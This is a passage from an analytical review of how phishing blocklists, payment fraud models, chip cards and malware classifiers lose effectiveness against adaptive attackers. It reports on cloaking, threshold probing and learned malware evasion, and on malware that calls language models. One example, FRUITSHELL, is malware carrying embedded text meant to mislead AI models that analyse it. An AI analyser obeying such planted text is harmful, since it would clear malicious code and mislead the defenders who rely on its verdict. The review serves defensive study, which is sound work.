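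To plot the course of an attack, they counted only customers whose accounts criminals later entered or used for fraud. The average times were as follows:

| Event | Time relative to detection |
|---|---|
| First visit by a non-victim, probably the attacker testing the site | 9 h 42 min before |
| First victim | 8 h 44 min before |
| Address appears in a phishing feed | 0 |
| Browser warnings approach their full effect | About 7 h after |
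| Last victim | 12 h 26 min after |

About 62% of the victims fell for the phishing before it was detected and 38% afterwards. (The published figures, 62.73% and 37.73%, add up to more than 100%, so one of them must be a misprint.) Reports from victims would not have eliminated the delay before detection, since the first one arrived on average 9.6 hours after the first email.

The warnings worked well once they appeared. Within an hour of detection, attacks were 72% as effective as before, and by the end of the second hour they were 44% as effective. From the seventh hour onwards, their effectiveness stayed below 10% of the original level.

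The 38% are victims whom the blocklist failed to protect even after detection. The count excludes anyone who saw a warning and turned back, so the share of potential victims who arrived after detection must have been higher.

### How much a late entry can save

A simple calculation shows how the lag limits protection. Suppose that N people would visit a phishing site at an even rate over L hours, and that the warning appears after D hours. By then N · D/L people have already visited. The share that the warning can protect is therefore at most

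1 − D/L

if D is less than L, and zero otherwise. It is a maximum because some people use browsers without warnings or ignore the ones they see.

In Oest and colleagues' study, the average attack lasted 21.2 hours (L) and was detected after 8.7 hours (D), so a warning at the moment of detection could protect at most 59% of visitors. Including the seven hours before the warnings reached their full effect raises D to 15.7 hours and lowers the maximum to 26%. The true limit lies between these two figures, because the warnings stopped some people during those seven hours.

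Delay matters much more in short campaigns. If a campaign lasts two hours, a blocklist entry that arrives after one hour can protect half the visitors, and one that arrives after two hours protects none. Google's 2024 change could cut the delivery delay by at most an hour, which would raise the maximum share of visitors protected by about five percentage points for a 21-hour campaign and by as much as 50 for a two-hour one.

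Victims do not visit phishing sites at an even rate. Attackers send their emails in large bursts, so if recipients respond quickly, many of the visits would come near the beginning, and a late blocklist entry would protect fewer people than the formula suggests. Some people also open old emails. A day after detection, visits were again growing faster than the number of emails sent.

Averages also hide a few very large campaigns. The top 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the targeted victims, and the largest ran for 259 days on one hijacked domain. A nine-hour lag can still matter in a campaign that long, because attackers change addresses. When Oest and colleagues reported addresses from campaigns of this kind, the attackers had moved to other paths or subdomains by the time the old addresses were on the lists. For a blocklist entry, L is therefore the life of the address, which can be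 far shorter than the life of the campaign.

### Harmless pages for crawlers

Attackers can also increase D by cloaking. The server examines each visitor's network address, browser and other details, and shows a harmless page or an error message to anyone who looks like a security crawler. The classifier then has nothing suspicious to score, and the phishing site's address stays off the list until someone finds another way to see the page. Cloaking is now routine. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an analysis that found it in 2,831 of 2,933 phishing kits.

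In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of cloaking by setting up test phishing sites. In April 2023, 10% of the sites without cloaking were on Google's blocklist within an hour and 51% after seven days. Most of the cloaked sites were still unlisted after seven days. Because the researchers controlled the sites, this is better evidence that evasion works than a collection of real attacks could provide. But the test sites had no spam campaigns or victims, so Google had fewer chances to notice them than it would real ones.

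Chrome also has classifiers that run on the user's device and check the same page the user sees, which gets around cloaking aimed at crawlers. If a page scores high enough, the browser shows a warning and reports the address to Google, which can add it to the blocklist for all users. These classifiers detected only 14% of phishing sites and consistently missed pages without a login form.

Redirects are also associated with slower listing. Lee and colleagues found that Safe Browsing took an average of 68 hours to list ordinary phishing addresses and 131 hours to list redirected ones, but the medians were much closer, at 4.9 and 5.7 hours. They also say that frequent changes of appearance prolong a site's life, because sites that changed more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with less than two hours for sites that changed once. This evidence is weak because their crawler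 visited every 30 minutes, so a site had to survive for more than two days before it could show 100 changes.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Lee and colleagues followed 286,237 phishing addresses over five months, starting when each one appeared in the feed of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Half were offline within 5.5 hours, although the mean lifetime was 54 hours. Safe Browsing listed only 18.4% of them, and 84% of those listings came after the site had gone offline, so about 3% of the addresses were listed while the site was still up.

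The study gives an overall mean site life of 54 hours, but its separate means for listed and unlisted sites imply about 40. Google is also not a member of the working group and does not receive its feed. The discrepancy in the averages is too small to change the general finding that most sites disappear before Google lists them.

Most of these addresses were never on Google's list, so their short lives are not evidence that attackers were reacting to it. In 64% of cases the site became unreachable because its domain name stopped working, which can happen when a registrar suspends the name or when the attacker gives it up.

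In 2024 Google gave an even shorter estimate, putting the life of most unsafe sites at less than ten minutes, but it did not explain how it measured this. Lee and colleagues could only count sites that lasted long enough for someone to report them, and they measured each site's life from the time of the report, so the two figures may describe different populations. In a two-week pilot in early 2026, *TraceScope* (2026) found 40 links already dead when its system tried to open them, leaving 71 to examine.

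The most recent test of blocklists is by Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*. In October 2026 they used an AI system to find 4,042 new scam sites among newly registered security certificates, and checked each one in browsers for seven days. Only 934 were phishing for passwords, and the others included fake shops, investment schemes and job offers.

| Study | Sites | Coverage at the start | Coverage later |
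|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, 2008 | Phishing, under 30 minutes old | Under 20% for most toolbars | 47–83% after 12 hours |
| Pourmohamad and colleagues, 2023 | Test sites without cloaking | 10% within an hour | 51% after 7 days |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2026 | All scam sites | 16% at first check | 33% after 7 days |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2026 | Sites imitating banks and card companies | 44% at first check | 70% after 7 days |

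The last three rows give figures for Safe Browsing. It also caught 44% of all the password-phishing sites at first check in 2026. That is higher than in 2008, but the comparison may not be like for like, because the 2008 sites were less than half an hour old and some of the 2026 sites may have been online for longer before the first check. The later figures are no better than those of 2008, even though Kaur and colleagues reported every site to the blocklists as soon as they found it. Google has shortened the last step, delivery to the browser, but there is no good evidence that the whole lag has shrunk relative to the life of an address.

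A bank can still act after a blocklist fails to keep a victim off a phishing site. In Oest and colleagues' data, the first fraudulent transaction came an average of 5.2 days after the victim's visit, although the quickest came in less than an hour. The company used the same logs to secure tens of thousands of accounts.

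## Payment fraud models: decay hidden by late labels

Banks and payment companies check each payment with a combination of hand-written rules and trained models. This check is one of the last defences against a loss once a criminal has someone's card details, often from a phishing site. The criminal finds out within seconds whether a payment went through, but the company may need months to find out whether it was fraudulent. Anyone measuring how fast these models decay has to wait just as long for the same information, and companies publish very little of their data.

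### Cloned phones in the 1990s

*Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) described the problem early on, in a study of mobile phone cloning. Mobile phones at the time broadcast two identifying numbers without encryption. A criminal with a fairly cheap receiver could pick up those numbers and program them into another phone, and the network then charged the customer for the criminal's calls. According to Fawcett and Provost, criminals constantly changed their strategies in response to new detection techniques, and the fraud could look significantly different by the time an analyst had tuned a detector by hand. They did not measure how long this took.

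Their own program, DC-1, derived its rules from call records. It compared fraudulent and legitimate calls on the same account, because a night-time call from the Bronx is suspicious for a customer in Connecticut but not for one who lives in the Bronx. In a test where 20% of days contained fraud, a detector that never raised an alarm would have classified 80% of days correctly. DC-1 classified 92% correctly, and a combination of 13 existing methods managed 90%. The combination had taken several person-months to build, while DC-1 took several hours of computing. Two checks that the industry thought reliable, for simultaneous calls and for impossibly fast travel between calls, reached only 82%.

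Fawcett and Provost also compared a fixed detector with one whose alarm threshold they reset whenever the amount of fraud changed. The fixed detector cost more to use, and the difference grew as the share of fraud moved further from 20%. The criminals' methods stayed the same in this simulation, so a fixed threshold can evidently become unsuitable even if nobody evades it. The simulation doesn't measure how quickly real criminals adapt.

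Fawcett and Provost got their labels from customers who disputed calls on their bills. They waited two weeks before collecting the data so that more of the recent fraud would have been discovered. Some labels were still wrong, because the customer and the phone company usually agreed on a range of dates instead of going through each call.

### Rules, a model and an investigator

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a card company's system in detail. The payment terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active. Blocking rules then refuse clearly suspicious payments, such as an internet payment on an unsecured website. These rules have to work in milliseconds and raise very few false alarms. Investigators write them by hand and keep them secret, so the unsecured website example is invented, though realistic.

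If no blocking rule matches, the company authorises the payment. The system then adds information about the cardholder's past spending and applies scoring rules. One such rule might give a score of 0.95 to a card used on two continents within an hour. A trained classifier separately estimates the probability of fraud from many features. Investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and block any card that a criminal has used. In this system, the classifier therefore runs too late to stop the first fraudulent payment on a card, but it can help prevent later ones.

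Other companies run the model before approving a payment. Stripe's *How we built it* describes Radar, which assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under a tenth of a second. Merchants can add their own rules to allow or block payments. Stripe reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At those rates, about half of the payments Radar blocked would be legitimate even if it caught every fraud.

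The right threshold also depends on the size of the payment. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system at Amazon that combines the scores of several models and decides which orders to investigate. Let s be the estimated probability of fraud and v the value of the order. The seller earns a margin m on an honest order and loses a share d of the value on a fraudulent one. An investigation costs c, and annoying an honest customer costs f. Accepting the order is then the better choice if

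s < (c + f + vm) / (v(m + d) + f).

Suppose m is 10%, d is 90%, c is $5 and f is $10. The seller should accept a $50 order if the probability of fraud is below 33%, but a $500 order only if it is below 13%.

### What an approval reveals

A thief can exploit this formula without knowing it. Suppose a simple rule refuses payments above a fixed amount. If an order for $500 fails and one for $50 goes through, the thief knows the limit is somewhere between them. Each further test can halve that range, so five more tests would narrow it to about $14. Real systems are harder to probe because they use many features and may flag the tests themselves.

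Butler and colleagues report that fraudsters do search for holes in this way, and that fraudulent orders then tend to gather just below the decision line. FraudFox therefore gives extra weight to new labelled orders near the line. If D is an order's distance from it, the weight is

γ = β · e^(−αD),

where α and β are constants that the company can adjust. The system can also give less weight to old orders, so that it follows recent fraud more closely. In an artificial test, one of two fraud scores was nearly perfect and the other nearly useless until they suddenly swapped roles. A model with fixed weights kept making large errors, while FraudFox recovered. Amazon uses the system, and Butler and colleagues show a visible reduction in fraud losses after its introduction. They do not report how quickly the old weights decayed.

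Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, a study with Microsoft, also report that fraudsters constantly test for loopholes and place many more orders once they find one. In one example, fraud was concentrated on one product on 1 March and on another by 15 April. The fraudsters may have switched because the seller had begun to block them, or because demand for the stolen goods had changed.

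Criminals also test stolen cards by attempting payments with many card numbers to find out which ones still work. Stripe reports that this practice, called card testing, is a growing part of the fraud it deals with. Many cards used from one internet address are a warning sign, and the company can act on it without waiting for a customer to complain.

### How most of the labels disappear

To retrain a model or measure its recall, a company needs to know which past payments were fraudulent. It gets this information at very different speeds:

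| Source of the label | Typical wait | Payments covered |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator's review | Minutes to hours | A small number of suspicious payments |
| Chargeback | Weeks to months | Approved payments that a customer disputes |
| No dispute | A month, for example | All other approved payments, which count as legitimate |
| None | Never | Most blocked payments |

The waits for reviews and chargebacks come from Mao and colleagues, and the month without a dispute comes from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. A chargeback is a refund that the cardholder's bank claims from the merchant after the customer disputes a payment. It is delayed because the customer has to notice the payment and the bank has to process the claim. If the customer never notices, the company eventually records the fraud as a legitimate payment and may train its next model on that wrong label.

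When a company blocks a payment, by contrast, there is no charge to dispute, so the company cannot confirm that the payment would have been fraudulent. Honest customers may complain about the refusal, but many will use another card or shop elsewhere.

Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, a Mastercard paper, illustrates the losses with an invented month in which criminals attempt 10,000 frauds:

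| Stage | Frauds lost at this stage | Frauds remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The bank declines the payment | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The report has not arrived when training starts | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| The label is wrong | About 200 | About 2,300 |

The model would learn from less than a quarter of the frauds, and banks that report quickly and frauds that customers easily notice would be overrepresented among them. Dhama also points out that an opponent could concentrate attacks where labels take longest to arrive. This would gain the opponent time even if the payments were no better disguised.

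The investigators' labels are recent, but they cover only payments the system has already flagged as suspicious. In their experiments, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. A classifier trained only on the results of these checks was good at choosing the next 100 cards but the worst of those tested at ranking all payments by risk, because it had learned almost nothing about ordinary ones. A new kind of fraud that scores low will not reach the investigators, so the company has to wait for chargebacks to discover it.

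A company can learn about blocked payments by letting a few of them through. If it randomly approves 1% of the payments it would otherwise block, each one that proves fraudulent represents about 100 others. The company loses some money on the fraud it lets through. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, a talk about Stripe's system, Senthil Nathan presents counterfactual evaluation as one of three major problems the company had to solve. Counterfactual evaluation estimates what would have happened under a different decision, and Stripe needed it both to measure the model and to obtain training data.

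### The blind period

Late labels can make a failing model appear to improve. Continuing Dhama's example, suppose the bank knows that all 4,000 blocked frauds were genuine. The model's true recall is 40%, but once every report has arrived, the bank knows of only 4,000 other frauds, so it calculates a recall of 50%.

The next month, criminals attempt another 10,000 frauds and the model blocks only 3,000, a recall of 30%. Customers will eventually report about 4,670 of the 7,000 that succeed, but only a quarter of those reports have arrived. The bank therefore knows of about 1,170 missed frauds and calculates a recall of 72%. Its calculated recall has risen from 50% to 72%, while true recall has fallen from 40% to 30%.

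Measuring every month at the same age, for instance 60 days after it ended, would avoid most of this error, but the bank would then learn of the decline two months late. Mao and colleagues compared fraud rates calculated at the time with rates for the same periods calculated later, when more chargebacks had arrived. The gap was smaller for the most recent transactions only because many of their chargebacks were still missing from the later calculation too.

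Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, say that labels usually arrive after one to six months and call this delay a blind period. With a hypothetical half-life of three months, a model would retain 79% of its recall after one month and 25% after six. If a model decayed within a few days, the decay could be complete before the first reliable labels arrived.

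PRODEM, the system that Sethi and colleagues developed at Mastercard, is designed to detect decay during the blind period. It uses a second model to predict the fraud model's errors. The developers train the fraud model on one period and the second model on the next, so that the second model learns from errors the fraud model makes as it ages. The second model then estimates how many of the fraud model's decisions on new payments are wrong.

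PRODEM typically raises an alarm if a model's estimated recall, the share of fraud caught by value, falls below 75% of its original level. It also does so if false positives, or the ratio of false positives to frauds caught, rise by more than 25%. A model with a half-life of three months would lose a quarter of its recall in about five weeks, so the alarm could come well before a label that takes six months to arrive.

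Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on two private datasets, one of which covered nine months and more than three million transactions a month. They report that PRODEM identified failing models before labels became available, and did so significantly better than statistical tests and recent drift detectors. It was also better at detecting an increase in false positives.

This might not work well against a new attack. The second model also needs labelled examples, so if labels take six months, its information about errors is at least six months old. If the fraud model misses a new type of fraud, the second model may miss it too. In the larger dataset, the bank had declined about half of the transactions, and those would not normally have reliable labels. The published formula for the share of fraud caught also divides by the total value of actual fraud, which is unknown during the blind period,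 so a company would have to estimate that total separately.

Some companies use early signals as temporary labels. *Mind the Gap* describes how Meta uses this approach for customers who fail to pay, because the true outcome may take weeks or months to appear. The temporary labels are less accurate but more recent, and in live use they produced a statistically significant increase in revenue. The benefit of recent labels therefore evidently outweighed the loss of accuracy. However, failure to pay is not always fraud. A fraudster who knew which early signals mattered could also try to imitate an honest customer.

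### The few public measurements

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues provide some of the best public evidence on decay, from more than 75 million online card payments in Europe, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They measured a form of precision, the share of the 100 checked cards that criminals had used. This was more useful than recall to the investigators, who wanted to avoid wasting their limited time.

In one comparison, a classifier with immediate labels for every payment did better than a similar classifier whose training data were a week older. The immediate labels were an artificial benchmark that no company could obtain, and real chargebacks often take much longer than a week to arrive.

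Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also joined ten pairs of non-consecutive months to imitate a sudden change, and measured how much precision fell from the first month to the second. It fell by 12.5% for a classifier that used only delayed labels and by 7.7% for one that also used the investigators' recent findings. From a starting precision of 40%, for example, these losses would bring it down to 35% and about 37%. Both classifiers continued to learn every day, so neither figure is the decay rate of a frozen model.

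The researchers ran a frozen classifier alongside an updated one for ten months, but they published the result only as a graph. They write that the frozen classifier did better, which is almost certainly a slip, because they use the comparison to show that the data had changed. All the classifiers' results fluctuated with the amount of fraud. Precision peaked in February 2015, when criminals used the most cards, and was low in October 2014, when they used the fewest. If criminals use only 50 cards on a given day, even a perfect classifier that selects 100 cards will have a precision of 50%. Precision can therefore fall in a month with little fraud even if the classifier has not decayed.

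Changes in legitimate spending make decay even harder to measure. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, studied in-shop payments made with Belgian cards from March to May 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a classifier to tell which day a payment came from, which it could do only if spending differed between the two days. The 92 days fell into four groups that almost exactly matched the calendar: working days, Sundays and public holidays, school holidays, and the end of the week.

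Most of this change was therefore temporary. A model that did badly on a Saturday could work normally again on Monday. Adding the type of day as a feature improved one measure of a fraud classifier's performance from 0.199 to 0.204, but without that feature the same measure varied from 0.131 to 0.288 between test weeks. A company would need many weeks of data to distinguish gradual decay from fluctuations this large. According to *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), most studies detect a shift only when performance drops. If labels arrive late, a company that does the same may not detect a shift until months after it happens.

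Mao and colleagues also found that a fixed model performed much worse on later payments, but they showed this only in a graph. They tested another model that received frequently updated information about recent fraud rates. With false positives held at 0.5%, it caught 2.2% more fraud than the fixed model for one business and 12.3% more for another. These figures are not decay rates either, because the researchers split the payments at random between training and testing, so both models trained on payments from the same dates as the test payments.

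Companies' own announcements are even less informative. Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* repeats Stripe's claim that new models reduced fraud by over 25% without raising the false-positive rate. Stripe had begun training new models every night, but it had also added hundreds of signals and changed its algorithms. The 25% therefore does not measure how much worse a model gets after a day or a month without retraining.

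Stripe's *AI for fraud detection* claims that fixed limits and blocklists worked for decades until criminals figured them out. Mao and colleagues write that fraudsters may find another weakness as soon as a merchant changes its strategy. Neither gives a measured reaction time. Both statements come from people who sell or build adaptive fraud detection, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a particular rule fails.

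The reasons for this scarcity have changed little since Fawcett and Provost tried to compare DC-1 with commercial systems. Phone companies concealed how much fraud they suffered and how well they detected it, and vendors treated the details of their products as trade secrets. A bank that published the half-life of its rules would also help criminals decide how long to keep testing them. Outside researchers usually depend on a company for data and have to leave out important details.

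### Why chips are hard to copy

Some payment controls last much longer than the rules and models that score transactions. Banks have used chip cards for more than 20 years, and criminals still cannot easily copy the chip. This is an important test of Bolton and Hand's argument in *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002) that fraudsters will usually get round preventive technology if they have enough time.

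The magnetic stripe on an older card holds fixed data. Anyone who reads it once can write the same data onto a blank card, and a terminal cannot tell the two apart. A chip contains a secret key k, which it uses to calculate a new code for each payment:

code = MAC_k(amount, transaction counter, number from the terminal).

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value that is practically impossible to calculate without the key. The bank can repeat the calculation and check the result. A criminal who records one code cannot use it for the next payment, because the counter and the terminal's number will be different. To make a working copy of the card, the criminal would have to extract the key from hardware designed to protect it, or find a fault in the way the card, terminal and bank exchange messages.

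The mobile phone industry had already encountered the same difference between a fixed secret and a calculated code. According to Fawcett and Provost, some networks asked customers to enter a PIN before each call. But phones broadcast the PIN unencrypted, like the identifying numbers, so criminals with better equipment could steal it too. Authentication with a secret key was much more secure, and some people expected it to end cloning eventually. But it needed new phones and switches, and about thirty million phones in use in the United States could not support it.

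Chip cards had a similar weakness when they were introduced. Most still carried a magnetic stripe for use in older terminals. Criminals could copy the stripe onto a counterfeit card and use it in any shop, including those abroad, that still accepted stripes. The chip's protection therefore spread only as fast as banks and shops replaced their equipment.

Where chips replaced magnetic stripes on payment cards, counterfeit fraud in shops fell and criminals made more use of online payments. A customer buying online typically enters the card number, expiry date and security code, which a thief can steal and reuse without copying the chip. Some of the growth in online fraud would have happened without chips, because online shopping was growing anyway.

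### Does displacement count as decay?

How much a defence has decayed depends on which attacks are counted. Suppose a chip check stops 95% of attempts to use counterfeit cards, and these make up 80% of all attempted card fraud. The check then stops 76% of the total. If criminals move online until counterfeits make up only 20% of attempts, it stops 19% of the total, although it still stops 95% of counterfeits.

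Nobody has learned to evade the chip in this example, so its recall on the attacks it was designed to stop has not decayed. The shift to online fraud is still adaptation if the chip caused it. Similarly, when Instagram limited automated likes, the services that sold likes moved that business to other networks. A bank would overestimate how much the chip had helped its customers if it looked only at counterfeit fraud, and might wrongly conclude that criminals had defeated the chip if it looked only at total fraud.

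Displacement can also happen between companies. Fawcett and Provost expected criminals to avoid a phone network that adapted quickly and look for easier victims, which would help the network but might not reduce fraud overall. The overall benefit of a control depends on what else criminals can do. If online fraud takes more work or earns less than copying cards, some of them will commit less fraud or give up. But a control against card copying can last for decades without reducing total losses much if online fraud is just as easy.

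## Automated attackers: learned evasion and rewriting by language models

Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors find gaps in a defence by trial and error. Until recently a person usually decided what to try next, but software can now do this. In laboratory tests, programs that have learned to evade malware detectors get past most of them within a few attempts. Criminals and state-backed groups also use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write spam and parts of malware. There is much less evidence on whether this makes rules decay faster in real use.

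### Learning how to evade

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to alter Android malware so that detectors would miss it. The program chooses from a fixed set of changes, each of which adds a fragment of code from a harmless app. These additions make the malware look more like legitimate software to a classifier and, in principle, leave it working as before. At each step, the program either makes another change or submits the app to the detector. It receives a large reward when an app gets through and a small penalty for every change and every failed attempt. Over thousands of practice runs, it learns a policy, a general method for choosing the next step based on the app's current features.

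Most earlier attacks on Android detectors started from scratch with each app, searching for changes that would evade detection. A policy trained on some apps can be applied to others that were not in its training data.

In the main tests, the attacker could see only whether the detector classified an app as malicious, not the score, and it had at most 20 attempts per app. It practised beforehand on a surrogate detector that it had trained on different apps. By contrast, the simulated spammer that Dalvi and colleagues used in 2004 knew every parameter of the filter.

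McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. They attacked seven kinds of classifier, each with three sets of features. They tested only malware that all seven classifiers detected in its original form, so every successful evasion was due to the changes made to the malware.

| Attack | Success when surrogate and target were of the same kind | Success over all combinations | Average attempts over all combinations |
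|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Best earlier Android attack | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

A program that chose at random and had learned nothing still evaded detection 59.4% of the time, three quarters of REPLICANT's success rate. Much of REPLICANT's success therefore reflects how easily added code misleads these classifiers. Learning raised the success rate and reduced the number of attempts.

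The policy also transferred well to detectors it had not trained against. When the researchers altered apps to evade the surrogate and sent them unchanged to the target, only 43.3% got through. The policy did much better because it could keep changing an app after a failed attempt. Its success rate was 96.6% when the surrogate and the target were the same kind of classifier trained on apps from different years, so retraining on another year's apps gave little protection against it.

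### Older classifiers are easier to evade

McFadden and colleagues also measured how the classifiers aged when nobody attacked them. On average, classifiers trained on apps from 2021 caught 64% of other malware from that year, 36% of malware from 2022, 13% from 2023 and 5% from 2024. Between 2022 and 2023, the rate of decay was

λ = ln(36.2/13.4) ≈ 0.99 per year,

which gives a half-life of about eight months. The half-life was about the same in the following year, but about 14 months between 2021 and 2022.

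These figures depend heavily on the definition of malware. The researchers counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. When they required four engines, average recall was 84% in 2021, 53% in 2022 and 34% in 2023, which is a half-life of about 18 months. The stricter definition probably removed many doubtful or unusual apps that were hard to recognise.

An ageing classifier misses more malware even without an attack, and the malware it still catches is easier to disguise. REPLICANT evaded detection 70.0% of the time with malware from the classifier's training year, 78.7% with malware from a year later, 89.4% after two years and 95.4% after three. This is probably because the newer malware that was still caught scored only just above the detection threshold, so the attacker needed fewer changes.

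### Five ways of maintaining a classifier

In the most important test of how long a rule lasts, McFadden and colleagues followed the classifiers month by month for up to three years. They compared a classifier without updates with four ways of maintaining one. In active learning, experts labelled 400 new apps a month. In adversarial training, the defender ran 15 rounds of simulated attack and retraining before deployment. The third method used adversarial training and then active learning. The fourth, which the researchers call robust active learning, also ran one round of simulated attack on each month's new malware and retrained on the results.

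The attackers' policies stayed fixed. One attacker had full knowledge of the detector, including its scores, and the other received only its verdicts. F1 is measured on unaltered apps, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Defence | Average F1 over the period | Evasion with full knowledge | Evasion without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
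| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Keeping up with drift and resisting evasion were largely separate problems. Active learning nearly doubled the F1 score but hardly hindered the attackers, because it trained the classifier on new malware in its original form and not on the same malware with harmless code added. Adversarial training helped against evasion but not with drift, because its altered samples all came from old malware. Avast likewise found that adversarial training was a poor way to predict real changes in malware.

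When active learning followed adversarial training, about a fifth of the attacks succeeded again, apparently because training on ordinary new apps erased part of what the classifier had learned from simulated attacks. Robust active learning avoided this by including altered malware in every update. It handled drift as well as active learning did and resisted evasion nearly as well as adversarial training.

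An F1 score of 49 is still poor, given that the same kinds of classifier averaged 80 in their first month without any special training. In this test, the combined method solved the evasion problem but dealt with drift only as well as active learning did. Adversarial training also lowered the average first-month score from 80.4 to 74.8.

The fixed policies make some defences look better than they would against an attacker that kept learning. In a separate test, attackers had unlimited access to adversarially trained classifiers. REPLICANT evaded them 9.9% of the time and an older method 16.3%, compared with 0.1% in the long test. One kind of classifier still missed 51% of the older method's attacks.

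The test may also underestimate active learning, because the monthly updates contained none of the attacker's altered apps. If criminals had used the policy widely for three years, the defender would probably have collected some of those apps and learned from them. The 98.2% therefore does not show that one attack policy could defeat a well-maintained product for years.

### When the attacker finds new changes

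Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the changes that the defender knows about. To test what happens when the attacker discovers others, McFadden and colleagues trained classifiers against half of the available changes, then gave the attacker, REPLICANT, the rest in steps. REPLICANT evaded detection 8.7% of the time with only the original half and 91.3% of the time with the full set.

A classifier can therefore still become obsolete after adversarial training. The experiment does not measure its half-life, because the researchers added new changes in stages rather than at the speed real attackers discover them. The protection could last for years if attackers took ten years to double their stock of changes, but if an AI system could invent and test new ones in a week, the defender would have to repeat the training about every week.

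### Do the altered programs still work?

The researchers calculated how each of REPLICANT's changes would affect the features a classifier uses, but did not build or run the altered apps. They assumed, based on earlier work, that the malware would still function.

This assumption is doubtful. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) compared how original and altered apps behaved on a real phone. It tested an earlier method of transplanting code from harmless apps, which is one source of REPLICANT's changes. In its original form, the method produced only four complete apps in 100 attempts against Drebin, and none ran properly. After the researchers repaired the method, 32 of 50 apps still behaved as before, according to the paper's results table (the text gives 38).

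If 64% of REPLICANT's apps also still worked, its overall success rate would fall from 78.8% to about 50%. This is a rough estimate, because the share that still works probably depends on how many changes each app contains. Earlier studies often checked only that an altered app could be installed or would start, so their success rates may also be too high.

Scano and colleagues largely avoided this problem by making smaller, more careful changes, after which 46 of 50 apps still worked. Their attack evaded the four research classifiers 85–100% of the time within 40 attempts. They put the success rate at 78–92% after allowing for apps that no longer worked.

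They also submitted the apps to the roughly 70 antivirus engines on VirusTotal. On average, 27% of the engines flagged the original malware and 13% flagged the altered versions. Merely signing the apps with a new certificate, which changed their hashes but not their code, lowered the detection rate to 22%. The attack made at most ten attempts per app, and the analysis averaged about a minute per app.

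That is much faster than the hours or days a vendor may need to obtain a new sample and write a rule for it. But VirusTotal's scans do not fully test the products, which may also use behaviour rules. The altered apps evaded many scanners on the day of the test, but the results do not show how long they would have kept evading them.

Some evidence suggests that several layers of detection cope better with automatically altered files than a single layer does. In *Adaptive Detection of Polymorphic Malware*, Swami, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a conventional mutation program to produce 88 test files. Antivirus engines caught 34% of them, hand-written rules 74% and software that monitors a computer's activity 76%. Together, the three caught about 92%, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. This evidence is weak because the files were harmless, which gave antivirus engines less reason to flag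 them. The researchers also developed their rules from the test files, which probably raised the rules' detection rate.

### Malware that calls a language model

A program like REPLICANT can only choose from a list of prepared changes, whereas a language model can write new code. Malware could in theory call a language model repeatedly to rewrite itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first such malware the group found. The 2026 update adds another example from the following months.

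| Malware | Role of the language model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that search for, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that downloads and starts other malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system information | In real use |
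| QUIETVAULT | Searches an infected computer for passwords and other secrets | In real use |
| FRUITSHELL | None, but it contains text meant to mislead language models that analyse it | In real use |

None of the three kinds of malware that attackers were actually using rewrote itself. PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, was designed to ask Google's Gemini model for new code that antivirus programs would not recognise. One version was supposed to rewrite its entire code every hour. But its developer had disabled the function that would have installed the new code, and the malware could not yet break into a victim's computer or network. Google shut down the accounts and other resources behind it.

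Even a working version of PROMPTFLUX would have changed its files more slowly than conventional polymorphic malware, which can give every victim a different file. A language model's advantage would be that it could make more varied changes. If it rewrote all of the code, including any loader, a generic signature might fail, but a rule based on the malware's harmful behaviour might still work if that behaviour stayed the same. PROMPTFLUX would also have needed a connection to Gemini, which Google could block.

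PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw calling a language model in a live operation. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. It used an openly available Chinese model to generate short commands for collecting files, whereas ordinary malware would have contained the commands. This could defeat a signature that matched particular commands. The malware's developers also added obfuscation to later samples, but Google does not attribute that to the model.

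HONESTCUE, which appeared in September 2025, comes somewhat closer to evasion. It requests part of its code from Gemini and runs it in memory, so there is no file for a scanner to examine. One person or account submitted a series of slightly different samples to VirusTotal, possibly to test them against antivirus engines by the old method of trial and error, apparently still directed by a person.

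Defenders who use language models to judge suspicious programs, as Trident does, have to consider that a program may contain text written to influence the verdict. FRUITSHELL contains such text, but Google does not report whether the text worked.

Google reported in February 2026 that it had not seen state-backed groups gain any breakthrough capability from AI. That assessment covers activity up to the end of 2025, when models were considerably weaker than they are now. Google also has its best view of how people use its own model, and attackers who run a model on their own computers are much harder to observe.

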